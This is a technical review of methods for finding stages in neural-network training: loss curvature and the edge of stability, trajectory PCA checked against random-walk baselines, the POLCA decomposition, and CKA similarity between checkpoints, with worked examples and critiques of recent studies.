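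*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) lists transitions in training, including three that researchers have identified from curvature: the shift from rising to fluctuating sharpness, the stabilization of the space spanned by the top eigenvectors, and a structural change in the full spectrum. None of these geometric changes shows by itself that the network has acquired a new mechanism. The theory of progressive sharpening also has a gap. Cohen and colleagues didn't know why it occurs, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) objects that earlier accounts presumed it without defining its mechanism.

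### Curvature during language-model training

Language models train on small random batches, usually with the optimizer Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Random batches and Adam both change the theory. Cohen and colleagues found that under plain gradient descent on random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value, although the learning rate and batch size strongly influence it. For Adam, the relevant quantity is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after it is scaled in the same way as the steps. With standard settings and training on the full dataset, this eigenvalue plateaus at about 38/η, according to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026).

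Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, say that Hessian-vector products are hard to use on large language models because the fastest attention code often doesn't support second derivatives. They measure critical sharpness instead. At a checkpoint, they try larger and smaller steps in the direction of the optimizer's next update until they find the learning rate η_c at which the loss starts to increase. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c, and finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

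For gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length along each eigenvector. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, and a tenth of the squared length lies in the steep direction, critical sharpness is 2.9, while ordinary sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is 20. The two measures can therefore change differently during training. In a small image classifier trained on full batches, ordinary sharpness rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the threshold. A detector could place stage boundaries at different training steps depending on which measure it used.

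Kalra and colleagues also trained a GPT-style transformer with a common schedule, in which the learning rate rises, stays constant and then decays. The rescaled sharpness fell during the rise, stayed flat during the constant phase and increased during the decay, so a stage detector based on it would largely have recovered the schedule's phases. In the public checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell quickly at first and then increased through the rest of training. This is good evidence that progressive sharpening occurs at a realistic scale, but the increase doesn't divide training into stages. The learning rate was also decaying throughout the increase. This decay raises the stability threshold, and the researchers expected the sharpness to rise with it.

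Language models don't always train at the edge of stability either. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. Around each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for negative curvature, and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. If the simulation became unstable at a learning rate close to the one used in training, they counted the checkpoint as at the edge. Many were, but a large enough cut in the learning rate could move training off the edge, and small batches often kept it away. The threshold also depends on how much the Hessian varies between batches, so comparing the sharpness with 2/η isn't a sufficient test for the edge.

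Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout language-model training, usually less than a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. This confirms that the checkpoints weren't minima, which an LLC estimate doesn't reveal. Single-batch measurements need care, though, because the smallest eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is on average too low and the largest too high.

Curvature has been more useful for managing training than for dividing it into stages. *Taming Curvature* uses a running estimate of the largest eigenvalue to decide when to add depth to a transformer, and reports fewer loss spikes. Kalra and colleagues studied OLMo-2's move from general text to mathematics using a variant of critical sharpness that measures how large a fine-tuning step can be before the loss on the original data increases. Their measurements suggested a training mix with about 70% original data,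 and in their experiment a mix with about 60% gave the best balance between learning mathematics and keeping general knowledge. This prediction about behaviour was successful, but it was tested on a single model, and the researchers caused the transition themselves by changing the data.

### Where curvature and degeneracy part

Simple polynomial losses illustrate what the Hessian leaves out. Hoogland and colleagues give the exact LLC at the origin for each loss below, and differentiating twice gives the Hessian values.

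| Loss | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

In w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, the parameters w₂ and w₃ each contribute ¼ to the LLC, but the Hessian's rank at the origin is the same as if they had no effect on the loss. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have an all-zero Hessian at the origin, but very different amounts of low-loss volume. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the loss is at most 0.0001 over about 0.9% of the area for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and 19% for w₁²w₂⁴. The second region is larger because w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes.

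The table somewhat understates the Hessian's usefulness, since a real checkpoint never sits exactly on such a point. The curvature a short distance away is not zero. For example, w⁴ has a curvature of 0.12 at w = 0.1. But the curvature then depends on how far the checkpoint is from the minimum, so it is still a poor measure of degeneracy.

Curvature can also change without any change in degeneracy. Multiplying w₁² + w₂² by 100 raises the largest eigenvalue from 2 to 200 and the trace from 4 to 400, but the LLC remains 1 because steepness affects only the constant in the volume formula.

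The rescaling of layers described earlier has a similar effect. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and its loss is (uv − 1)². It computes the same function and fits perfectly at both u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1. The sharpness at a perfect fit is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. This difference affects training, because a learning rate of 0.02 would be stable only at the first point, but it would wrongly suggest that the network had reorganized. The LLC is ½ at both points, but with the sampler settings from Hoogland and colleagues' language model, and treating the loss as quadratic, its estimates would be about 0.23 at the first and 0.49 at the second.

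The trace and the largest eigenvalue can also miss changes in large networks, where a few steep directions outweigh a huge number of shallow ones. If a network has ten directions with a curvature of 100 and a million with a curvature of 0.0001, the steep directions contribute 1,000 to the trace and the shallow ones only 100. If half the shallow directions became completely flat, the largest eigenvalue wouldn't change and the trace would fall by less than 5%. The true LLC would fall by 250,000, and even the estimate, with the same sampler settings, would fall by about a third. The rank would also fall in principle, but real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so measuring it requires choosing a cutoff. Yao and colleagues likewise warn that the top eigenvalues may not represent the landscape of a network with millions of parameters, which is why they also compute the trace and the full spectrum.

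### Following the loss along steep directions

The best reply on behalf of curvature is to use the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden improvements that happen at different times. Their method, POLCA, separates these by example and by direction in parameter space. At regular intervals it finds the steepest directions of the Hessian that are perpendicular to those it has already collected. For a direction b and an example x, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along b:

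(b · gradient of the loss on x) × (b · change in the parameters) + a correction for curvature.

Adding up these amounts over training gives a separate loss curve for each example in each direction. POLCA groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, assuming these examples depend on the same skill. It discards directions along which the average loss rises over the whole run, because the steepest directions often reflect oscillation rather than learning.

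Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA, which assigns changes in loss to curvature directions, on a transformer with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Carrying has a known definition, so the researchers could test whether POLCA finds a skill that can't be seen in ordinary loss curves. When they grouped the digits by those curves, at most 51% of any group involved carrying. The purest group reached 97% with POLCA and 79% with an older method that assigns changes in loss to individual parameters.

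The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it repeats the grouping for every direction and so has many more chances to produce one very pure group. But one of its first two directions already gave a group in which 90% of the digits involved carrying, so the extra chances alone don't explain the result.

The evidence that these skills appear suddenly is weaker. The researchers date a breakthrough to the step where a curve accelerates most. They call a group's breakthrough hidden if its average date comes after the ordinary loss flattens, at around step 1,000. By this rule, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had hidden breakthroughs, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. Even a gradual curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so this percentage mainly shows that the curves changed late.

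The researchers also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group they could describe with a simple grammatical label. One group consisted of places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because there was no independent list of skills to compare the groups with, and the researchers refined the labels by hand after looking at the examples.

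POLCA shows that the steep directions can carry information about particular skills even when sharpness does not. It is less clear that this result depends on curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that directions that take less compute to find could probably replace the Hessian's eigenvectors with little loss in the quality of the groups. If so, much of the gain comes from splitting the loss by example and direction, and other ways of choosing the directions might work about as well.

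## The case for trajectories, measured by principal components of weights and outputs

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In trajectory PCA the points are checkpoints, so the directions come from the training path rather than from the loss landscape around any one checkpoint. The method reduces a training run in millions of dimensions to a curve in two or three. It doesn't require second derivatives, a sampler or knowledge of the task. Carroll and colleagues trace it to molecular biology, where researchers used it to study the motion of proteins.

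### From checkpoints to a curve

The researcher first builds a matrix F with one row per checkpoint. A row holds either the network's weights or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The next step is centering, which means subtracting from each column its average over all checkpoints. Singular value decomposition then writes the centered matrix as

F = U D Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the principal components, which are orthogonal directions. The diagonal matrix D holds their singular values d₁, d₂, … in descending order, and component k accounts for a share d_k² / (d₁² + d₂² + …) of the variance. Multiplying a checkpoint's centered row by the first two columns of V gives its two coordinates. Joining the checkpoints in order of training gives the curve.

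Suppose a network's two outputs are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) at three successive checkpoints. Their mean is (1, ⅓). Component 1 is the first output, with 75% of the variance, and component 2 is the second output, with 25%. Measured from the mean, the coordinates on component 2 are −⅓, ⅔ and −⅓, so the curve turns at the middle checkpoint. A researcher might read this turn as a stage boundary, where the network stopped approaching one solution and began approaching another. On a longer curve, the slope rule that Hoogland and colleagues apply to the LLC would mark such peaks and troughs in a component's coordinate.

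### Weights or outputs

PCA of weights records every change in the parameters, including changes that don't affect the network's function. The two equivalent networks from the discussion of sharpness, with u = v = 1 and with u = 10, v = 0.1, are about 9 units apart in weight space. PCA of weights would therefore show a large change between them, while PCA of outputs would show none.

Outputs can also be compared between networks, even networks of different sizes, because two networks' outputs for the same input correspond, whereas the third weight in one network has no particular relation to the third weight in another.

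PCA of outputs can't detect a change of mechanism that leaves the outputs unchanged. Its results also depend on which inputs are used. In a grokking run, for example, a researcher who recorded outputs only on the training pairs could miss most of the improvement on the held-out pairs.

### A family of transformers between two solutions

Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to outputs in the version of in-context linear regression that uses a fixed list of M hidden vectors. Ridge regression is the general solution to this task, and dMMSE is the solution tuned to the list. The researchers trained 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters, from the same starting weights for 150,000 steps. Only M differed, ranging from 1 to 32,768 (2¹⁵), and one further network got a fresh vector for every sequence.

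Each list contained all the shorter ones, so every network trained on the first vector. The researchers generated 512 test sequences from that vector and recorded each network's 16 predictions per sequence, for a total of 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They stacked the 2,203 checkpoints from each run into one matrix of about 53,000 rows and ran a single PCA on it. This method, which they call joint trajectory PCA, puts all 24 curves on the same axes.

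The first two components accounted for 27.5% of the variance. Component 1 followed the loss on the test sequences, so it roughly measured training progress. Component 2 followed the difference between ridge regression and dMMSE, although the researchers used neither formula to fit the components. They computed the formulas' predictions separately and plotted them on the same axes to see which solution each curve approached. The third to fifth predictions in a sequence contributed most to component 2. This makes sense because a few examples can't determine the hidden vector's eight entries, so early predictions depend heavily on what the network assumes about the vector.

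When M was very small, the curves went straight to dMMSE. With M from 16 to 128, they first bent towards ridge regression, more strongly as M grew, and then turned towards dMMSE. With M at 182 and 256, they finished between the two, and with M at 362 or above, they went to ridge regression and stayed there. Three smaller architectures gave similar curves.

Carroll and colleagues also measured each network's loss on sequences from fresh hidden vectors, which falls as the network approaches ridge regression and rises as it specializes. This loss was lowest at step 2,570 for M = 16 and at step 14,700 for M = 128. These minima coincided with the turning points on component 2, giving the turning points independent support. The researchers say they treat the turns as meaningful only because of this agreement.

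This is the best evidence for trajectory PCA as a signal. A researcher using the loss to find the transition has to know to test on fresh vectors, whereas PCA found it in the networks' outputs on familiar questions. But the experiment's design made the transition easier for PCA to find. The networks differed only in the length of their lists, which controls how much they memorize, so the difference between memorizing and generalizing was bound to be prominent in the combined data. A developer with one large training run has no such family of runs to compare.

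### What the LLC estimates added

Carroll and colleagues explained the turn using the Bayesian trade-off between loss and degeneracy. For intermediate M, they expected dMMSE to have the lower loss and ridge regression the lower LLC, so the trade-off would favour ridge regression at first and dMMSE later. For small M, dMMSE should have both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so training should go straight to it. For large M, dMMSE's advantage in loss should be too small to matter during the run.

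Consistent with this account, the difference in loss between the two formulas shrank as M grew. A formula has no weights and so no LLC, so the researchers estimated the LLC of fully trained networks, using those with short lists as proxies for dMMSE and those with long lists as proxies for ridge regression. The LLC estimates for dMMSE rose with M and passed the level for ridge regression at about the value of M where the curves began to bend, as predicted.

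Other results fit less well. The dMMSE estimates stopped rising once M passed 32, which surprised the researchers, who suspect that the networks hadn't fully matched dMMSE. Some of the sampling chains at the end of the small-M runs also hadn't settled. Under the Bayesian account, ridge regression should always give way eventually, but the networks with long lists never left it. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity and too little training, among other reasons, without reaching a conclusion.

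They also estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it spiked near the step where the loss on fresh vectors was lowest. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weaker or absent, although both PCA and the loss on fresh vectors showed the turn. These later turns came close to a period when the LLC fell in every run, possibly because of the same weight collapse that Hoogland and colleagues had found in their regression model. Carroll and colleagues think this decline may have hidden the transition. In these runs, the LLC curve was therefore a less reliable signal than PCA, although the final LLC estimates helped explain why the transition happened.

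### The same curves from a random walk

A turning point can appear even if a network learns nothing. In the three-checkpoint example above, the two steps, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. Two random steps in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles too, so three successive points of a random walk with equal steps form nearly the same triangle, with shares of about 75% and 25% and a turn in the middle.

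Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the general case. In a long random walk of n steps, in a space with many more than n dimensions, the coordinate on component k follows the smooth wave cos(πkt/n), where t is the step. Component k accounts for a share

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two combined oscillations draw. For the first two components, it is a parabola.

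Component 2 turns exactly halfway through the walk, and component 3 turns at one third and two thirds. In a walk of 10,000 steps, the slope rule would place boundaries near steps 3,333, 5,000 and 6,667, although the walk has no stages. A high share of variance in the first two components doesn't show that stages exist either, because those components hold 76% of the variance in a walk of pure noise.

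Adding momentum to the walk doesn't change these shares in the long run. A constant drift becomes component 1, and the other components still look like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk inside a quadratic bowl, where a pull towards the minimum balances the noise. The walk spreads freely at first and then wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum. If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the flattest directions eventually dominate the PCA. The top principal components of the weights can therefore be the directions that affect the loss least, whereas the Hessian's top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most.

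A trained network's path through weight space can look like a random walk when projected onto its principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, at every step of three 1,500-step stretches of training. Each component's share of the variance was similar to that in a random walk, except that component 1 had a larger share. In the middle of training, the projected paths also strongly resembled those of a random walk, even though the network had learned to classify 71% of its validation images correctly. According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, the 2016 paper *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories* had already reported oscillations and Lissajous curves that were hard to explain.

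The problem isn't confined to random walks. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a demonstration by Shinn (2023) that PCA extracts oscillating components from signals that merely vary smoothly over time or are shifted copies of each other. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of such shifts with a simple calculation. Suppose that every neuron i has the same response z(t), but with its own strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i. Its activity is then approximately

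a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t),

where z′ is the rate of change of z. The second term produces a second component, although there is only one underlying signal. The same calculation applies to a network whose outputs all go through one transition at slightly different steps. The second component would rise and fall during the transition, which could look like a visit to an intermediate solution that never existed.

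Some turning points may still be meaningful. *The purposeful drunkard* (Vaintrob, 2025) treats the random walk as the null hypothesis for any data in which each state develops from the last. A reply to Vaintrob's post argues that when a system develops in stages, component 1 tends to track how far development has progressed, and that component 2 then tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint of training. The commenter had only a partial proof and advised caution, but the idea fits the curves from Carroll and colleagues, which turn at very different steps in runs of equal length.

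### Drift in weight space

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) applied PCA to the weights of a 51-million-parameter language model trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. About a tenth of the training sequences were memory tests, in which the model had to recall the value paired with a codeword. Xu trained the model for 10,000 steps with each of two random seeds, doubled the importance of the memory tests in the loss at step 4,000, and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps.

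Xu leaves the data uncentered. Each row is the displacement of the weights from their starting point. Subtracting the average row would remove much of the steady movement away from the start, which Xu wants to measure. Without centering, the first principal component accounted for 78% to 81% of the squared displacement in every layer. Xu concludes that the path is overwhelmingly one-dimensional and that the optimizer creates its main direction.

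But a random walk scores just as high on this measure. Without centering, its first component's share rises from 6/π² to 8/π², or 81%. Xu also repeated the analysis with every row scaled to length 1, so that later checkpoints, which lie farther from the start, would not dominate. The effect of this scaling can also be calculated for a random walk with equal steps.

| Share of squared displacement, all layers together | Random walk | Xu, first seed | Xu, second seed |
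|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 81% | 79.1% | 79.3% |
| Component 1, rows scaled to length 1 | about 70% | 71.4% | 71.7% |
| Component 2, rows scaled to length 1 | about 13% | 12.1% | 11.8% |

Given this close match, a share of about 80% is no evidence that the weights moved in a preferred direction. The match doesn't prove that they moved at random, and Xu's steps weren't equal, because the learning rate rose and then decayed. Xu doesn't compare the share with a random walk.

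Xu also infers that the optimizer builds component 1 by accumulating small, consistent biases in the gradients. Gradients from single batches were almost perpendicular to component 1, but in early training the total change in the weights over 200 steps had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.32 with it. (The cosine is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.) However, PCA constructs component 1 from these same 200-step changes, so some alignment is inevitable. Even in a random walk of 50 equal steps, the cosine between a step and component 1 starts at 0.2 and declines to zero.

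Xu's experiments with other optimizer settings don't show how much of component 1 is optimizer drift either. When Xu shortened AdamW's running average of squared gradients to a single step, component 1's share of the scaled rows fell from 69% to 53%, but its share of the unscaled rows hardly changed. The weights also moved more than a thousand times as far and the model failed the memory test, so the run differed from a normal one in more than the averaging. Under gradient descent on random batches, with or without momentum, component 1's share was nearly 100%, but those runs trained poorly, ending with losses of 5.1 and 8.1 against 1.6 for AdamW. Their straight paths may largely reflect weight decay, which pulls all weights directly towards zero.

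One result does differ from a random walk. When Xu fitted component 1 separately to the steps before and after step 4,000, the two directions had a cosine of 0.32, whereas in a random walk they would be nearly perpendicular. But after about step 5,100 the weights were moving backwards along the main direction of the full run, so the overlap doesn't have to mean that they kept going the same way.

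Component 1 mostly missed the changes in behaviour, which is a bigger problem for detecting stages. In one run, the model's accuracy on the memory test at unfamiliar distances swung between 40% and 78%. Component 1 had a cosine of 0.20 to 0.31 with the direction from a peak in accuracy to a neighbouring trough, so it captured at most a tenth of the squared change. Components 2 to 6 captured 60% to 67% of the remainder with one seed but only 15% to 22% with the other.

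The distance of the weights from the line of component 1 was more informative, but its relationship to accuracy reversed during training. In the first 4,000 steps, the distance tended to rise and fall with accuracy, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.76 for the two seeds. After step 6,000, it tended to rise as accuracy fell, with correlations of −0.73 and −0.79.

The change to the loss at step 4,000 is a known event to test against. Using a sliding window of ten checkpoints, Xu found that the main direction rotated fastest around step 5,000. Each window covers about 2,000 steps, so the timing is only approximate. Xu does not report a full-length run without the change, so it is unclear whether the direction would have rotated anyway.

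### Checking a turning point

A random-walk baseline is the most direct check. It should match the real run's step sizes and the number and spacing of its checkpoints, because all three affect the shares and the positions of the turns. PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so if most checkpoints come from early training, early changes dominate the components. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints. They got similar curves with logarithmic spacing alone, but noticeably different ones with even spacing alone.

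Known solutions provide another check, because a turn towards the predictions of ridge regression is more informative than a turn towards an unlabelled region of the plot. Two components still show only part of the distance between a network and a solution, so researchers should also measure it on the full set of outputs. Carroll and colleagues did this and found that the networks with intermediate M came close to ridge regression before moving away from it.

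Projecting several runs together also helps by showing whether turning points move when the researcher changes something that should move the transition. A joint projection needs a different baseline for the share of variance. In a space with enough dimensions, 24 unrelated random walks of equal length from a common start would put only about 7% of their variance into the first two joint components, because their directions would be nearly orthogonal. The 27.5% that Carroll and colleagues found is well above this baseline, even though it is far below the 76% for a single walk. It suggests that the runs moved in shared directions, which is unsurprising for networks that learn related tasks from the same starting weights.

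These checks are all retrospective. Researchers normally fit PCA after training ends, and both the averages and the components depend on every checkpoint, so adding later checkpoints can move a turning point that seemed settled. In a random walk, component 2 turns at step 5,000 if the record covers 10,000 steps, but at step 10,000 if it covers 20,000.

A developer could instead fit the components to finished runs and project a new run onto them as it trains. Outputs suit this better than weights because they mean the same thing in every network. The axes would then stay fixed, but they would reveal only transitions that resemble those in the earlier runs. The developer could also recognize a turn only after the curve had moved away from it.

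## The case for representations, measured by similarity between checkpoints

A network's activations are the numbers its units compute for a given input. The network represents properties of the input, called features, as patterns in these numbers, so a reorganization of the features should be visible in the activations. Activations also partly avoid the drawbacks that weights and outputs have in trajectory PCA. In the network from the discussion of sharpness, moving from u = v = 1 to u = 10, v = 0.1 multiplies the hidden activation by ten but leaves the output the same, and a similarity measure that ignores overall scale correctly registers no change. Activations can also be compared layer by layer, which helps locate a change, and collecting them takes only forward passes.

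### From activations to a score

Two networks can hold the same features in different units, so comparing them unit by unit can make them look more different than they are. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between inputs instead. The researcher feeds the same n inputs to two checkpoints and records one layer's activations in matrices X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, then subtracts each column's mean. The matrix XXᵀ lists how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs at one checkpoint, and YYᵀ does the same for the other. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as long vectors. It equals

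CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The score is 1 if the two sets of similarities match up to a constant factor, so rotating the activations or scaling them all equally has no effect. Stretching only some directions lowers it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA was designed this way because a measure that ignored every invertible linear transformation would give the same result for any representations with at least as many units as inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed CKA for neural networks and showed that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, where earlier methods failed.

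Suppose a layer holds two centered, uncorrelated features. The second has r times the amplitude of the first, and a later checkpoint has lost it entirely. Then

CKA = 1 / √(1 + r⁴).

If the features are equally strong, the score falls to 0.71. If the second feature has a tenth of the first one's amplitude, the score falls only to 0.99995, although the network has lost a whole feature in both cases. The drop is so small because a tenth of the amplitude is a hundredth of the variance, and CKA squares the variances. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves more generally that if the centered similarity matrix changes by a fraction ε of its size, CKA falls by at most 2ε². Here ε is 0.01, so the score could not have fallen below 0.9998.

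A layer with many features can lose a strong one with almost no change in CKA. If the layer has k equally strong, uncorrelated features and loses one, the CKA between its representations before and after the loss is √(1 − 1/k), which is 0.9995 for 1,000 features.

### Reading a checkpoint heatmap

Computing CKA between every pair of checkpoints gives a square table, usually drawn as a heatmap. The table below is for a layer that starts with one feature and gains a second, equally strong one between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

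| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The two blocks of high similarity along the diagonal suggest two stages. If the new feature had a tenth of the old one's amplitude, every similarity would round to 1.00.

Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints takes less compute than comparing every pair, but it can hide a gradual transition. A score of 0.71 between two checkpoints corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. If that change were spread evenly over ten intervals, neighbouring checkpoints would differ by 4.5 degrees, for a score of 0.997, but the full heatmap would still include the 0.71. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) describes the conversion from score to angle. The conversion makes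 small changes in scores near 1 easier to compare.

Uneven spacing between checkpoints can also produce blocks in the heatmap. Suppose a representation drifts at a constant rate and the researcher has saved checkpoints at steps 100, 200, 300, 5,100, 5,200 and 5,300. The heatmap will have two clear blocks because of the gap between steps 300 and 5,100. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the same drift produces a band along the diagonal.

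### Where similarity marked a transition

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared checkpoints of three public language models with about a billion parameters each. They measured the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations, rather than CKA, and accuracy on subject–verb agreement. Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90%, and its activations became very different from those of the earlier, nearly random checkpoints. A smaller shift came at 1 billion tokens, when the model had learned agreement with irregular plurals but not yet harder cases in which a distracting clause separates subject and verb.

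In OLMo-1B, the researchers marked shifts at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. Accuracy mostly levelled off after that, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens. Similarly, BLOOM-1B's accuracy was stable after 55 billion tokens, but its activations changed subtly until 341 billion.

These results don't show that similarity alone would have found the transitions, because the researchers chose the checkpoints using both measures together. In Pythia-1B, accuracy alone would have been enough to find the main change. Similarity is more useful if the later drift, which occurs while accuracy is stable, reflects a real reorganization. Bayazit and colleagues have some evidence that it can. They trained crosscoders, networks that learn one shared dictionary of features for several checkpoints, and estimated how much the model's agreement predictions depended on each feature at each checkpoint.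 Pythia's accuracy was stable between 4 and 286 billion tokens, yet one feature, a detector of prepositions, mattered almost exclusively at the later checkpoint. The crosscoders covered only the final checkpoint and others chosen for their shifts, so it is unclear how many such features would appear between two checkpoints with very similar activations.

Unlike CKA, cosine similarity compares each unit with itself, so it would fall if the same features merely moved to different units.

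In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) did use CKA, and in much more detail. They trained image classifiers, mainly a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, for up to 4,000 epochs and drew a heatmap for each layer. They describe three phases: learning general features, memorizing mislabelled or unusual examples, and further change after the network fits the whole training set. In the heatmaps, blocks of high similarity lined up with these phases at the ResNet's first layer and the output of its fourth block, but not throughout the network. The blocks were clearer in the vision transformer, where layers changed together. They were also clearer with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam.

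The start of the third phase is a better test of CKA than the start of memorization. Sharon and Dar defined the third phase as starting where the training error fell below 0.001, a rule that doesn't involve CKA. They placed the start of memorization by hand, using the CKA heatmaps, because no mathematical condition worked in every experiment. A block edge there is therefore weak evidence that CKA detects stage changes. That boundary has some independent support, though, because it lies near the point where the error on mislabelled or unusual examples falls fastest.

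Their results also show why one row of a heatmap, which compares a single checkpoint with all the others, can mislead. After convolutional networks trained with Adam fit the training data perfectly, their first-layer activations were more similar to those of the untrained network than to those from the epochs with the lowest test error before that point. The row for the untrained network would have made the layer seem to undo its learning.

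### High similarity while performance improved

Reinforcement learning of language models is the clearest case in which CKA stayed nearly constant while behaviour changed. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied models that went through mid-training, an extra phase on selected mathematics, code and science data, followed by reinforcement learning. It compared activations before and after reinforcement learning and tested the models on 200 mathematics problems not used in reinforcement learning.

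| Model | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Lowest CKA of any layer, Wikipedia | Lowest CKA of any layer, math prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 75.5% | 79.5% | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 43.1% | 64.6% | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| Nemotron-H | 61.6% | 83.0% | 0.9999 | 0.9993 |

Runwal and colleagues summarize the scores as above 0.998 throughout and conclude that reinforcement learning works within the structure that mid-training created.

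There are good reasons to think CKA was largely right. In the two models whose weights the researchers analysed, reinforcement learning changed the weights by only about 0.03% of their overall size, several hundred times less than mid-training did. CKA also did not always stay near 1, since mid-training lowered it in Granite's final layer to about 0.63 on math prompts and 0.89 on Wikipedia text. Reinforcement learning may mostly have made the models more likely to use methods they already had. Small changes in each token's probability can add up over an answer of more than a thousand tokens.

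But the scores don't rule out new features. By the two-feature formula, a score of 0.9993 is compatible with the appearance or loss of a feature with 19% of the dominant one's amplitude. The researchers also averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, so a feature active on one token in a hundred would contribute a hundredth of its strength to the average. And they measured activations on supplied text rather than on the models' own reasoning, where much of the improvement presumably occurred. In all three models, CKA was slightly lower on math prompts than on Wikipedia text, so the small change was at least partly specific to the subject of the training.

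Using too few inputs could also inflate the scores. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) notes that the standard CKA estimator can give spuriously high scores when there are few inputs and many dimensions, citing *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). For unrelated random activations in d dimensions, the expected score on n inputs is about d/(d + n). With 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for models of this size, that is 0.95. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the bias is smaller, as the scores for mid-training confirm. Runwal and colleagues repeated their calculation on random subsets of 100 inputs and found almost no variation, but this doesn't rule out a bias that raises every subset's score.

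Mid-training shows that the size of a representational change isn't a guide to improvement either. In one of Nemotron-H's later layers, CKA fell to about 0.41 on math prompts, the lowest value the researchers discuss, while the share of problems solved fell from 66.6% to 61.6%. The model's behaviour did change, though, with its typical answer becoming about four times as long.

Other kinds of fine-tuning can change representations far more than reinforcement learning did here. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, fine-tuned small language models to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. During training, the CKA between the deeper layers and their pre-trained versions dropped to between 0.25 and 0.49, while the early layers stayed stable. Their largest model scored 65.8 out of 100 on the task. With its pre-trained transformer blocks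 frozen, it still scored 44.7, compared with 26.1 for blocks with random weights. Much of the relevant information was therefore present before fine-tuning, so the large drop in CKA is better evidence that the network reorganized its representations than that it first acquired the information then.

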